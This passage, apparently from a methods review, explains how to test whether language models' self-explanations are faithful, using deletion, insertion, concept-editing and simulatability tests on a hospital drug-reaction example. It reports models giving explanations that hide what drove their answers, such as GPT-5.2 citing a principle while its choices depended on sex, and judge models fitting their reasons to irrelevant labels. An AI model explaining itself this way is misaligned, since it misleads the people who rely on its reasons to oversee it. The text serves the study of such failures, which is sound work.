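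Small checks can also look better than they are when nearly all the scores are high. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) had five models search computer logs for signs of an attack and explain what they found. For each attack a model correctly identified, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the model's explanation from 1 to 5 by how well a description of the real attack supported it. The average score was 3.79 when models decided whether an alert was a real attack, and between 4.23 and 4.64 when they looked for particular kinds of attack activity.

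Two of the researchers also rated 30 of these explanations. The weighted kappa was 0.409 between the two researchers and 0.575 between the judge and their consensus. These figures aren't directly comparable, because a consensus evens out differences between individual raters. In both comparisons, 93.3% of scores agreed to within one point, but that is easy to achieve when most scores are 4 or 5. Anand and colleagues call the method "reasonably reliable", which is fair for ranking explanations of real attacks on average, but 30 pairs aren't enough to establish how well it detects bad explanations.

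The scores also exclude explanations of false alarms. On one dataset, Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 116 of 145 harmless stretches of log as attacks. The researchers read the explanations of 19 false alarms that at least four models shared, and found that 18 relied heavily on suspicious-looking names. One model cited the name of a scheduled task, "clear_logs", as the "most damning evidence". A security analyst would want to know whether the judge rates such explanations as convincing.

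Missed attacks also don't affect the rating. Llama 4 Maverick scored a perfect 5.00 for explaining data theft, although it had found only one of the five thefts in one set of processed logs. Gemini 2.5 Pro found all five and scored 4.00. The judge was also one of the five models rated. It didn't obviously favour its own explanations, since GPT-5 and Llama scored higher than it did on every task, but only human scores for each model could rule out a bias.

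These newer results don't overturn the advice from 2024. Model judges can agree with people about as well as people agree with each other but still accept many bad explanations. The open models that rated legal passages for support and sufficiency agreed only loosely with a lawyer. Most of the models in these studies are old, and newer ones may be better judges, but an evaluator has to measure that on the explanations they want rated.

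### Judges that fit their reasons to a label

Judges usually give a reason for their rating, but that reason is another self-explanation and may not reflect what determined the rating. Reading the reasons may therefore not reveal bad ratings. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested this by changing a label that should have made no difference.

Five small open models judged which of two summaries was better and explained their choice. In most tests, the same language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other. The summaries appeared with no labels, with labels attributing one to a language model and the other to older software, with those labels swapped, or with a meaningless badge. The table shows how many times out of 1,000 each judge preferred summary 1.

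| Judge | No labels | Summary 1 labeled as a language model's | Labels swapped | Meaningless badge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 | 960 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 470 | 860 | 760 | 680 |
| Mistral-7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 460 | 750 | 750 | 230 |
| Zephyr-7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 920 |

The labels clearly affected the verdicts, but the cause is less certain than the paper implies by calling it "anchoring". A judge that simply favoured language models would have switched to summary 2 when the labels were swapped, and all five still preferred summary 1.

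The researchers then checked whether the explanation had shifted to suit the label in cases where the verdict stayed the same. A program scored each explanation 1 if its wording was closer to a description of the favoured label and 0 if it was closer to the other. Mistral scored highest, at about 0.43, and three of the judges scored 0.10 or less. Since 0.5 would be neutral, these scores are weak evidence that the judges fitted their reasons to the labels. The results for writing style are more persuasive. When the researchers padded one summary with redundant text, 30% to 55% of the explanations used language that matched the cue, for instance by treating length as detail. When they made the tone more confident, 48% to 67% did.

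Asking the judges to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding did not fix the problem, and it made them more susceptible to padding. A stricter procedure worked much better. The judge first wrote notes on each criterion, with quotations but no verdict, then scored the summaries using only those notes. With labels present, it called 82% to 93% of cases ties and split the rest almost evenly. Two people who checked 100 pairs also called over 90% of them ties.

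However, a judge that always declared a tie would have scored perfectly on this test. Tapwal and colleagues didn't show that the stricter procedure can still distinguish good summaries from bad ones, and they report no confidence intervals. The procedure is worth testing on the hospital's reasons by comparing its ratings with the experts'. As with human raters, the evaluator should hide from the judge which model wrote each reason, and could rerun a sample with an irrelevant note such as "reviewed by pharmacy" to see whether the ratings change.

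### Why a judge cannot observe faithfulness

Like a human rater, a model judge that reads only the note, the item and the reason can't tell whether the reason is faithful. If the hospital model extracted item A from the drug's name alone, its reason could still match a faithful one word for word. A more capable judge would have the same problem. So would a copy of the model that wrote the reason, because the copy has no record of what drove the earlier extraction.

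A reason the judge marks as ungrounded can still be faithful, since the model may have extracted the item because it misread the note.

Brassard and colleagues asked raters which answer an explanation supports, and treated a mismatch with the model's answer as a sign of unfaithfulness. An explanation can support the model's answer and still be unfaithful, so this test can't confirm faithfulness.

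A judge can still help process the results of a faithfulness test. For example, it could classify whether an explanation mentions a hint that the evaluator planted, or read the model's outputs for the original note and for a copy in which the rash began before the amoxicillin. In both cases, the evidence about faithfulness comes from changing the input and running the model again.

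## Testing an input-level explanation by changing the input

The hospital model answered "yes" and cited the amoxicillin rash. If the rash is the real reason, the answer should depend more on the sentences about it than on the rest of the note. An evaluator can test this by changing the note and running the model again. The evaluator might delete the cited text, alter a detail and check whether the new explanation mentions it, or ask an observer to predict the model's answers on similar notes.

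### Deleting the cited text or everything else

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined two scores for explanations that consist of passages from the input. Both use the probability of the answer that the model gave on the full input:

comprehensiveness = P(full input) − P(input without the cited text)

sufficiency = P(full input) − P(cited text alone)

A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness, because removing the cited text should lower the model's confidence. It should also have a low sufficiency score, because the cited text alone should produce nearly the same confidence as the full input. Negative comprehensiveness means that the model's confidence rose when the cited text was removed.

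The hospital model's explanation is free text, so the evaluator first has to decide which sentences it refers to. It mentions the first dose, the rash and the recovery, which are in sentences 2, 3 and 4. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.95 on the full note, 0.40 without those sentences and 0.90 with them alone. Then

comprehensiveness = 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55

sufficiency = 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05.

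Both scores support the explanation. The 0.40 also shows a weakness in the model, because the right answer is still yes. The shortened note still reports a cough from lisinopril and vomiting from codeine.

A better model could get a worse score, because the cough would also support its answer. If it gave "yes" a probability of 0.94 without the rash, 0.94 without the cough and 0.05 without either, comprehensiveness for the rash would be only 0.01, even though the model used the rash. The evaluator should therefore also delete combinations of passages. A program can easily run all 127 possible deletions for seven sentences. In a long record, the evaluator would have to delete groups of related sentences rather than individual ones.

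Many providers don't reveal probabilities, so the evaluator can estimate them by running each version of the note 100 times and counting the yeses. The comprehensiveness of 0.55 would then have a margin of error of about 0.1 either way. The sufficiency of 0.05 would have a margin of about 0.07, so the true sufficiency could be zero.

A drop in confidence also needs a comparison, because deleting any three sentences may lower a model's confidence. DeYoung and colleagues compared several ways of highlighting words with a random choice. On film reviews, they deleted each method's top-ranked 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and averaged the results. LIME, which reruns a model on many altered copies of a text and fits a simple model to the results, had a comprehensiveness of 0.187, against 0.058 for random words. Attention weights, which are numbers inside a model that control how it combines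 words, scored 0.129. The words highlighted using attention weights were a closer match to people's highlights than LIME's were, even though deleting them had less effect on the classifier.

Deletion can also make the text strange. If the evaluator deleted only sentence 3, sentence 4 would still report that a rash had gone, and the model's confidence might drop because the note no longer made sense. Retraining the model on texts with similar gaps would make such gaps familiar, but then the evaluator would be testing a different model.

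Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, instead replaced words with "REDACTED", told the model what this marker meant and allowed the answer "unknown". Accuracy on unaltered texts hardly changed when the prompt mentioned the marker, which suggests that the added instructions do little harm but doesn't show that the marker itself is harmless. The hospital's evaluator could compare deletion, a marker and an unremarkable substitute such as "Day 3: slept well". If all three lower the probability by a similar amount, the drop probably isn't caused by strange text.

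### Changing a word and looking for it in the explanation

Deleting sentences 2 to 4 removes the drug, the rash and the timing together, so the 0.55 doesn't show whether the model used the timing that its explanation mentions. To test this, the evaluator can edit the note so that the rash appears on day 1 and the amoxicillin starts on day 3. If the timing mattered, the probability of "yes" should fall towards 0.40. If it stays near 0.95, the model may have relied only on the drug and the rash appearing in the same note.

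In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (2023), Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues automated a test of this kind for small models they had trained to give answers and explain them. A program inserts a word or short phrase into the input. If the answer changes, the program checks whether the new explanation mentions the insertion, and marks the explanation as unfaithful if it doesn't.

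In one example, a text described a man in a black suit playing an instrument, and the model had to judge the statement "A tall person in a suit." It first answered that the text neither confirmed nor contradicted the statement. When the program changed "suit" to "blue suit" in the statement, the model answered that the text contradicted it, and explained, "A man is not a tall person." The explanation did not mention "blue", the word that had changed the answer.

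The program found such a failure on 37%, 52% and 59% of the inputs for the worst model on each of three datasets. Atanasova and colleagues warn against reading these figures as overall rates of unfaithfulness. The program tried many insertions in each input and needed only one failure, so more attempts could have raised the rates. An edit can also work indirectly, by making the model focus on other words, and an explanation that named those words would fail the test unfairly.

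They also adapted sufficiency to free text by building a new input from the reasons in the explanation and checking whether the model gave the same answer. Up to 40% of explanations failed this test on one dataset. The test would be a weak one for the hospital model. Almost any model given only "The patient developed a rash two days after starting amoxicillin, and the rash cleared after the drug stopped" would report a drug reaction, whatever had caused its answer to the full note. The score for which Dhaini and colleagues rewrote explanations has a similar weakness. Their prompts put the explanation in place of the text to be judged, so the score partly measures how the model reads an explanation.

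### Using probabilities instead of changed answers

In *The Probabilities Also Matter*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) identified two problems with the insertion test. A model could always pass by repeating the whole input as its explanation, since that would include the inserted word. The test also treats a shift from 49% to 51% in an answer's probability as important because the model's answer changes, but ignores a shift from 1% to 49%.

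They measured the size of the shift with the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities of all possible answers. For a yes/no question, this equals the size of the change in the probability of "yes". They then calculated the correlation between the size of the shift and whether the new explanation mentioned the inserted word. A positive correlation means explanations mention influential words more often than unimportant ones.

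The table shows four invented insertions in the hospital note, which start from a probability of 0.95.

| Insertion | New P("yes") | Shift | Mentioned in new explanation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "started *oral* amoxicillin" | 0.93 | 0.02 | No |
| "rash on *lower* trunk" | 0.91 | 0.04 | Yes |
| "widespread *longstanding* itchy rash" | 0.45 | 0.50 | Yes |
| "*viral* chest infection" | 0.65 | 0.30 | No |

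Only "longstanding" changes the answer, and the explanation mentions it, so the explanation passes the original test. But the model's confidence also drops sharply when the infection is viral, perhaps because viruses can cause rashes, and the explanation doesn't mention that the infection is viral. Scoring a mention as 1 and an omission as 0 gives a correlation of only 0.28. A real test would need many more insertions, across many notes.

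The two measures can rank explanations in opposite orders. These are the results for Llama 2 70B when it explained its answers after giving them.

| Task | Answer-changing words omitted | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence inference | 29.3% | 0.411 |
| Commonsense questions | 24.1% | 0.083 |
| Spotting nonsense | 70.0% | 0.172 |

The explanations of commonsense answers scored best on omissions and worst on correlation because they repeated so much of the question that they mentioned most inserted words, whether or not those words affected the answer.

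In their later study of 75 models, Siegel and colleagues found that evaluators can do almost as well without probabilities. Correlating whether the explanation mentioned the inserted word with whether the answer changed explained 92% of the variation in the probability-based score. In the same study, Qwen2.5-72B was 99.8% confident that a text did not settle whether an older man was outdoors. Inserting "greyish" before "building" made it 93.8% confident that he was outdoors, but its explanation didn't mention the word. A human reader would not have guessed that "greyish" mattered, which is a good reason to try insertions that look irrelevant.

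The correlation depends on how often the inserted words change the answer, which makes it difficult to compare models. Suppose explanations mention 80% of the inserted words that change an answer and 20% of those that don't. If half the insertions change the answer, the correlation is 0.60. If one in twenty does, it falls to 0.31, although the explanations are just as good at distinguishing the words that change the answer from those that don't. Evaluators should therefore also report the percentage of each group that the explanations mention.

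Another choice of denominator can hide failures. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) defines one score that counts every unchanged answer as a pass. If 10 of 1,000 edits changed the answer and the explanations mentioned none of those 10, the score would be 99%. The paper therefore also reports how often explanations mention the edits that did change an answer, which here would be 0%.

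Random insertions often read badly. Siegel and colleagues had a language model judge which insertions made sense and kept the best 20%, but some incoherent text remained. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) uses a GPT model to write 20 insertions for each input and adds quality checks. Better wording helps, but inserting a single adjective still can't reverse the order of the rash and the amoxicillin. A simple search for the inserted word also misses synonyms and doesn't show whether the explanation uses the word sensibly.

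### Estimating the effects of concepts

*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) changes whole concepts in a question, such as a patient's age or vital signs. A helper model lists the concepts and rewrites the question with one of them removed or replaced. The model under test then answers each version 50 times and explains its answers.

These runs provide two numbers for each concept. The causal effect is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the answers before and after the change:

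D = Σ P_new × ln(P_new / P_old),

where the sum covers all possible answers. In the hospital example, removing the rash would give 0.40 × ln(0.40/0.95) + 0.60 × ln(0.60/0.05), or about 1.14. The second number is the share of explanations which imply that the concept influenced the answer. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the two numbers across the concepts in a question. It is high when explanations mostly mention the concepts that mattered most.

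These estimates would be noisy with only fifty answers per version and a few concepts per question. Matton and colleagues reduced the noise by using a statistical model in which they assumed that similar concepts have similarly sized effects within a dataset. They tested three language models on 30 questions about social stereotypes and 30 from medical licensing exams.

| Model | Stereotype questions (90% interval) | Medical questions (90% interval) |
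|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The intervals overlap too much for the scores to establish which model is the most faithful. The individual cases are more useful. One medical question asked for the best long-term treatment for a 19-year-old woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice, refused food and fluids, and insisted that she was fat. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the description of her mental state on arrival had the largest effect (0.32), but none of the explanations mentioned it. Every explanation mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of only 0.07, and a doctor might still find those explanations sensible.

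A stereotype question described a rich man checking an oven and a low-income man asking for help with measurements, and asked who was generally incompetent. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o almost always declined to choose and said the question was ambiguous. When the researchers removed the references to the men's wealth, both models often chose the man asking for help, although the question was no less ambiguous. The references to wealth had apparently contributed to the refusals, perhaps because of safety training, but the models' explanations didn't mention wealth.

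This method still changes one concept at a time, and Matton and colleagues acknowledge that it sometimes fails when concepts are correlated. In the hospital note, removing the rash from sentence 3 has little meaning unless the helper model also removes "rash gone by day 5". The helper also makes mistakes, and an unintended change to a date could account for the whole effect, so a person should compare a sample of the edited notes with the originals.

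### Asking for explanations in a testable format

An explanation in free text may not say what should happen if the input changes. Madsen and colleagues therefore asked models for explanations that a program could test directly. They used three formats:

- A counterfactual explanation, for which the model edits the input itself, passes if the answer changes as requested.
- In a feature attribution, the model lists the words it needs in order to answer. A program redacts them, and the explanation passes if the model then answers "unknown".
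- In a redaction explanation, the model redacts those words itself, and the program applies the same check.

The model has to answer the altered input in a new session. Otherwise it may give the requested answer only because the request is still in its context.

The results depended on the model, the task and the format. Llama 2 70B's counterfactuals were faithful only for judging whether film reviews were positive, while its feature attributions were faithful only on two other tasks. For film reviews, counterfactuals worked best for Llama 2, feature attributions for Mistral 7B and redactions for Falcon 40B. These models are old, but evaluators still can't assume that a model that passes with one format will pass with another. Testing the hospital model's counterfactuals would therefore provide little evidence about its usual one-sentence reasons. *Investigating Training and Generalization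 in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same three formats and mainly relies on the same checks.

Suppose the evaluator asks the hospital model to change the note so that its answer would be "no", and the model removes only sentences 2 to 4. Its probability of answering "yes" is now 0.40, so it would usually answer "no" and the explanation would pass. The explanation correctly shows that the model gives the cough too little weight, although a pharmacist would rightly point out that the cough is still in the note.

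A model can also pass by changing too much. Siegel and colleagues note that the attribution and redaction tests don't limit how many words a model can select, so it could redact the entire text. Madsen and colleagues did not observe this, but an evaluator should still record how much text each explanation removes.

### Predicting answers on related inputs

Someone who understands how the hospital model decides should be able to predict its answers on other notes. A simulatability test measures how much an explanation improves those predictions. An observer, usually another language model, sees the original note and answer and predicts the hospital model's answer to a related note, first without the explanation and then with it. The increase in accuracy is called the simulatability gain.

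An observer who is already right most of the time has little room to improve. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues therefore divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalized simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.86, the normalized gain is 0.06/0.20 = 0.30, so the explanations removed 30% of the errors. A score of 1 means the explanations made the predictions perfect, and a negative score means they made the predictions worse.

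Suppose the hospital's observer predicts 200 answers, and its correct predictions rise from 160 to 172. The explanations may have corrected 20 predictions and spoiled 8. If so, and if the notes are independent, the 95% interval for the gain is about 1 to 11 percentage points. The evaluator should report both counts, because 12 corrections and no new mistakes would give the same net gain but be much better evidence for the explanations.

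### What the test found on 7,000 pairs

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. They turned records from seven datasets into yes/no questions on topics such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. The related inputs were also real records and differed from the original in at most two features, except for the moral dilemmas, which needed a different procedure. Each dataset supplied 1,000 pairs, and five observer models made the predictions.

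Explanations improved the accuracy of the predictions for every model, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, a normalized gain of 11.0% to 36.5%. The table includes the lowest and highest results.

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% |
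| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |

The normalized gain varied widely between datasets, averaging 42.8% on diabetes but only 6.0% on moral dilemmas, where it was clearly negative for some models. For Gemma 3 12B it was −30.4%, so the observers predicted that model's moral choices better without its explanations.

Some errors are unavoidable because models don't always give the same answer to the same input. Mayne and colleagues estimated the best possible score by running two models repeatedly and assuming an observer always predicted each model's most common answer. This limit was 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. Their actual scores were about 35%, so randomness can't explain most of the shortfall.

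A plausible explanation might help an observer even if a different model wrote it. To test this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. In all five families, normalized gain was higher with the models' own explanations, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 models, it was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with the replacements.

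Mayne and colleagues interpret the difference as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. The difference is consistent, but explanations by other models provided between 88% and 95% of the gain, so another model could supply most of the information that helped the observers. The rest might come from a model's access to the particular decision, or from stable habits, such as a tendency to give cholesterol a lot of weight, which would affect both its explanations and its later answers.

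The observers' own tendencies also affect the results. Without explanations, they wrongly predicted a change in 17% to 39% of the cases where the answer stayed the same. Explanations lowered this to between 12% and 20%. Mayne and colleagues think the explanations corrected the observers' bias, but a text that merely made the first answer seem firm might have a similar effect. A hospital evaluator could check this by replacing the explanation with an uninformative sentence, such as "The model considered the note carefully".

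Stronger observers also gained less accuracy, about 5 percentage points for the two strongest and 11 to 12 for the others. As a share of the possible improvement, the gains were roughly 24% for the two strongest and 33% to 36% for the others. The score therefore depends on the model, the observer and the inputs, so a hospital should use the same observers for every model it compares.

### Explanations that left every observer wrong

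An explanation was "highly misleading" if all five observers predicted the wrong answer after reading it. The reported rates ranged from 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1% for Qwen 3 0.6B. The term is a little too strong, because the definition doesn't require any observer to have been right before reading the explanation. Some of these cases may have been hard to predict anyway, or the model may have changed its answer at random.

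Other cases look more serious. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It continued straight and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved, again choosing to kill the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question. A reader who believed the stated principle would have wrongly expected the model to continue straight after the swap, and had no reason to suspect that sex mattered.

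Hidden bias does not seem to explain most of the failures, though. In the income questions, the misleading rate was about the same whether or not a person's race, sex or age changed, but it rose when education changed. In the breast cancer questions, it was 1.83 times as high when the use of radiation therapy changed. Mayne and colleagues think models mainly had difficulty describing how they used the features relevant to the task.

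### Realistic inputs can protect a false explanation

Mayne and colleagues used real records because edited inputs can be unrealistic. When they applied the method from *Walk the Talk?* to the breast cancer records, it produced medically inconsistent records. A model's answer about an impossible patient may reveal little about how it answers questions about real ones.

Real records preserve correlations that can make a false explanation predict well. Suppose a hospital model answers "yes" whenever a note contains an antibiotic and the word "rash". In most real notes that contain both, the rash probably did follow the antibiotic. The false explanation that the model checks whether the rash came after the antibiotic would therefore predict its answers well. A note in which the rash came first would expose the error, but a sample of real notes might not include one.

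The hospital therefore needs both real notes and edited ones that separate the stated reason from likely alternatives. A clinician should check that the edited notes could describe real patients. The results for real and edited notes should go in separate columns, because an explanation that does well on real notes and badly on edited ones probably describes a correlation instead of the rule the model uses.

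Changing two features at once is better than changing one, but it can still miss interactions. If a model recognized all three reactions in the hospital note, it might not change its answer until all three were removed.

An observer can also rely on outside knowledge. Mayne and colleagues borrow an example in which a model explains that a hummingbird weighs more than a pea because the hummingbird weighs 2 grams and the pea weighs 1 gram. The observer then predicts the model's answer to whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. The explanation doesn't mention the bill, so the observer has to guess what weight the model would give it.

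Comparing predictions with and without the explanation controls for knowledge the observer would have used anyway, but not for knowledge the explanation brings to mind. If the explanation reminds an observer that amoxicillin often causes a rash, the observer may predict better without learning anything about the hospital model. Substituting another model's explanation helps detect this, because it would provide much the same reminder.

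### Why prediction does not reveal the mechanism

Two models can give the same answers to every test note for different reasons. One might compare the date of the rash with the date of the first dose, while the other might rely on phrases that usually appear in notes about drug reactions. If both explained their answers by the timing, an observer would predict their answers equally well, so they would get the same simulatability score even though the explanation would be false for the second model.

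Conversely, a faithful explanation of a crude rule may produce little or no simulatability gain if the observer misapplies the rule or does not believe the explanation.

*On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) questions whether input-output tests measure faithfulness or only whether a model's statements and answers are consistent. A pharmacist deciding which notes to check by hand may only need explanations that reliably predict the model's answers. But an engineer trying to stop the model from reacting to the word "rash" needs to know what produces the answer, which a high simulatability score can't establish.

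## Testing an item-level explanation by removing its evidence

An item-level explanation quotes a passage as the evidence for one item. If the model relied on that passage, it should extract the item less often once the passage is gone. The evaluator can test this by deleting the passage and counting how often the item appears over repeated runs. Deletion scores for whole inputs instead compare the probability of a single answer, but counting is easier here because a model can word the same item in many ways.

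### Counting how often an item appears

The evaluator runs the same prompt 20 times on each of three versions of the note:

- the full note
- the note without the item's quotation
- the note without an unrelated passage of the same length, as a control.

The control is necessary because shortening the note might change the extraction regardless of which words are removed. Item A's quotation has seven words, so its control could omit "Takes lisinopril for blood pressure since March", a complete clause of the same length. Item B's quotation, "dry cough since April", has four words, so its control could omit "Day 1: started amoxicillin". "Admitted with chest infection" would be a poor choice because an infection is another possible cause of the cough.

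The evaluator also needs a rule, written before the runs, for when items from two runs count as the same. Here, a program first converts brand names to generic names and replaces synonyms from a fixed list, so that "itchy rash" becomes "rash". Items then match if they name the same drug and reaction, even if their quotations and reasons differ. An item that appears twice in one run counts once. The evaluator should count vaguer items, such as "amoxicillin, allergy", separately, because treating them as matches might hide a real change. Anyone who settles doubtful matches by hand shouldn't know which version of the note the items came from.

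The invented results are:

| Item | Full note | Without its quotation | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: amoxicillin, rash | 19 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| B: lisinopril, cough | 20 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

The evaluator should compare the note that lacks the quotation to the control, since both have lost the same number of words. For item A, the difference is 70 percentage points (95% interval about 40 to 84), so the quotation clearly mattered. A pharmacist could still infer the reaction from sentence 4, which describes a rash that went away after the patient stopped amoxicillin, but the model usually didn't.

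This result supports item A's quotation but only part of its reason, which also cites the timing. To test the timing, the evaluator can put the rash before the first dose, as in the input-level test, and count item A again.

For item B, the difference is only 10 points, with an interval from −11 to 31. The evaluator would need about 140 runs per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 95% to 85%. But more runs wouldn't explain why the model still reports a cough in 17 of 20 runs when the note no longer mentions one.

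Testing every item in a six-item note this way takes 260 runs, 20 of the full note and 40 more for each item, so most evaluators will have to test a sample of items. They should choose the items from an earlier output, because choosing them from the 20 full-note runs would slightly inflate the items' counts in those runs. Items that the model rarely extracts aren't worth testing, since a count of 3 in 20 can't fall much. The results should list these items as untested, not as failures.

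### Why item B survives the deletion

Either the rest of the note still contains evidence of the cough, or the model adds the cough because lisinopril is known to cause one. The only remaining evidence in the note is "Switched to losartan", a change doctors often make because of a cough, so the evaluator can delete that sentence too. If item B then disappears, the model was inferring the cough from the switch. If it still appears in about 17 runs, the name "lisinopril" is probably enough for the model to add the cough.

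A long record might mention the cough on several pages and in different words, so an evaluator could easily miss one. Substituting another drug avoids having to find them all. Amlodipine also treats high blood pressure, but it commonly causes swollen ankles, not a cough. The evaluator deletes the original quotation, changes every "lisinopril" to "amlodipine" and looks for the cough again. The two explanations predict opposite results:

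| Version of the record | Item to count | If other mentions supply the cough | If the model supplies a known side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every trace of the cough deleted | lisinopril, cough | Rare | Common |
| Quotation deleted, amlodipine substituted | amlodipine, cough | Common | Rare |

If the model extracts "amlodipine, swollen ankles" from a record that never mentions ankles, it is almost certainly adding side effects from memory. If it stops extracting the cough, the result is harder to interpret, because a careful model might read another mention of the cough and correctly decide that amlodipine is an unlikely cause. Substitution also works poorly on the short note, because the switch to losartan suggests a cough only if the earlier drug was lisinopril or a similar drug.

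Suppose the tests show that the model supplied a known side effect. Then the model didn't need Item B's quotation, but the item's stated reason, "Dry cough is a common side effect of this class of drug", accurately describes what the model did. An evaluator who gave the whole explanation one score would miss this difference. More urgently for the hospital, the model would report coughs in patients who don't have them.

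Even if the model still extracts item B after every deletion, it may have used the quotation when it was available. To test this, the evaluator can replace "dry cough" with "ringing ears", which few people would associate with lisinopril. If the model now extracts "lisinopril, ringing ears", it takes the reaction from the sentence when one is given and otherwise falls back on a known side effect. If it still extracts a cough, it is ignoring the sentence.

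### Correct citations that the model did not use

Wallat and colleagues use the term "post-rationalization" for cases in which a model answers from memory and then finds a document that seems to support the answer. In their example, a user asks for the capital of Germany. One document states that the capital is Berlin, and another states that Berlin has the best nightlife. A model answering from memory might cite the first document, and the citation would be correct even though the document played no part in the answer. It might also cite the second because it contains the word "Berlin".

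Under their definition, a citation is faithful only if the document had a causal effect on the statement. Deleting the document is an imperfect test of this. A model that learned the capital of Germany in training will answer "Berlin" with or without the document, so deletion can't establish whether the model used it. Changing the document to name a different capital isn't much better, because a sensible model might read the false claim, reject it and still answer "Berlin". Hospital notes are easier to test because a model can't have learned in training whether a particular patient had a cough or ringing ears.

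Some systems write the whole answer first and then search for documents to cite. Wallat and colleagues regard these citations as unfaithful by design, because the search cannot influence the answer. A hospital system that finds its quotations in a second call has a similar weakness, but the quoted sentence was already in the note when the model chose the item. The deletion test is still worth running on such a system because the sentence may have influenced the choice.

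A model can also rely on a passage that doesn't support its claim. Suppose the hospital model extracts "losartan, cough" and quotes "dry cough since April", but the cough began before the patient took losartan. If deleting the quotation makes the item disappear, the model used the quotation even though it doesn't support the item. Evaluators therefore still need to check whether the evidence supports an item that passes the deletion test.

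### Items that rest on several passages

Suppose a record mentions "rash with amoxicillin" in both the daily notes and the discharge summary. The model extracts the item in 95% of runs with both mentions, 95% with only one, and 5% with neither. Either mention is enough, so deleting one at a time would wrongly suggest that neither matters.

A common solution is to average a passage's effect over versions of the text in which other passages are present or missing. This is the idea behind Shapley values, which game theorists use to divide credit among people who work together. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, included a version of this method in MExGen, a program that scores the parts of a text by deleting them and measuring how much a model's output changes. For two neighbouring mentions, the score of each is

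½ × [(0.95 − 0.95) + (0.95 − 0.05)] = 0.45.

The first difference is the effect of deleting the mention while the other remains, and the second is the effect of deleting it after the other has been deleted. Each mention gets half the credit for the total drop of 0.90.

However, to save time, this version deletes passages together only if they are within one or two places of each other, so it wouldn't detect two mentions on different pages. MExGen's other main method, C-LIME, is a variant of LIME that deletes small groups of passages from anywhere in the text. With large language models, it deletes at most two passages at once and makes about five altered copies per passage. A record with 100 passages would get about 500 copies, which could cover only about a tenth of the 4,950 possible pairs.

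It's more efficient to use what is already known about the item. The evaluator can search the record for every mention of the drug or the reaction, delete them all, and then restore them one at a time. If the model extracts the item again when only the quoted passage is restored, that passage is sufficient, even if deleting it alone had no effect. If the item reappears only when several passages are restored together, the model needed to combine them. Item A may depend on more than one passage, because sentence 3 reports the rash without naming the drug.

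### Damaged sentences and neighbouring items

Deleting only the quoted words can leave nonsense. Without "dry cough since April", sentence 5 reads, "Takes lisinopril for blood pressure since March; before this illness." Deleting the whole clause would fix this, but then the control has to lose seven words too. Another option is to replace the quotation with "good appetite since April", which keeps the grammar and length. The control should then also receive a replacement instead of a deletion.

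Items in the same list can also affect each other, because each new item depends partly on the text the model has already written. In the input-level test, removing the sentences about the rash cut the model's "yes" answers to 40%, although the cough was still in the note. The model may therefore be less likely to list the cough when those sentences are missing. To check this, the evaluator should count every item in every run, not just the one whose evidence was removed.

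Suppose item B appears in 11 of the 20 runs without item A's quotation, compared with 20 on the full note. Asking about each drug in a separate call would show whether the rest of the list affects item B. If item B returns to about 20, the model probably left it out because item A was no longer in the list. If it stays near 11, the sentence about the rash seems to affect how the model judges the cough.

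The opposite can happen if the prompt limits the number of items. With a limit of two, deleting item A's evidence might lead the model to extract the codeine reaction in its place.

### Do models choose better evidence than a calculation does?

When a model quotes text as an explanation, it claims that the quoted text mattered. An evaluator can also calculate which parts of the text mattered and check whether they match the quotation. Published comparisons reach different conclusions about whether the quotation or the calculation is more faithful, largely because they calculate importance differently.

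Monteiro Paes and colleagues had two models summarize news articles and asked each model to rank the numbered passages that mattered most to its summary. They deleted the top-ranked passages, up to 20% of the text, and measured how much the output changed from the original summary. A higher score means the ranking put more influential passages first.

| Model and measure of change | Articles | MExGen (C-LIME) | Model's own ranking |
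|---|---|---|---|
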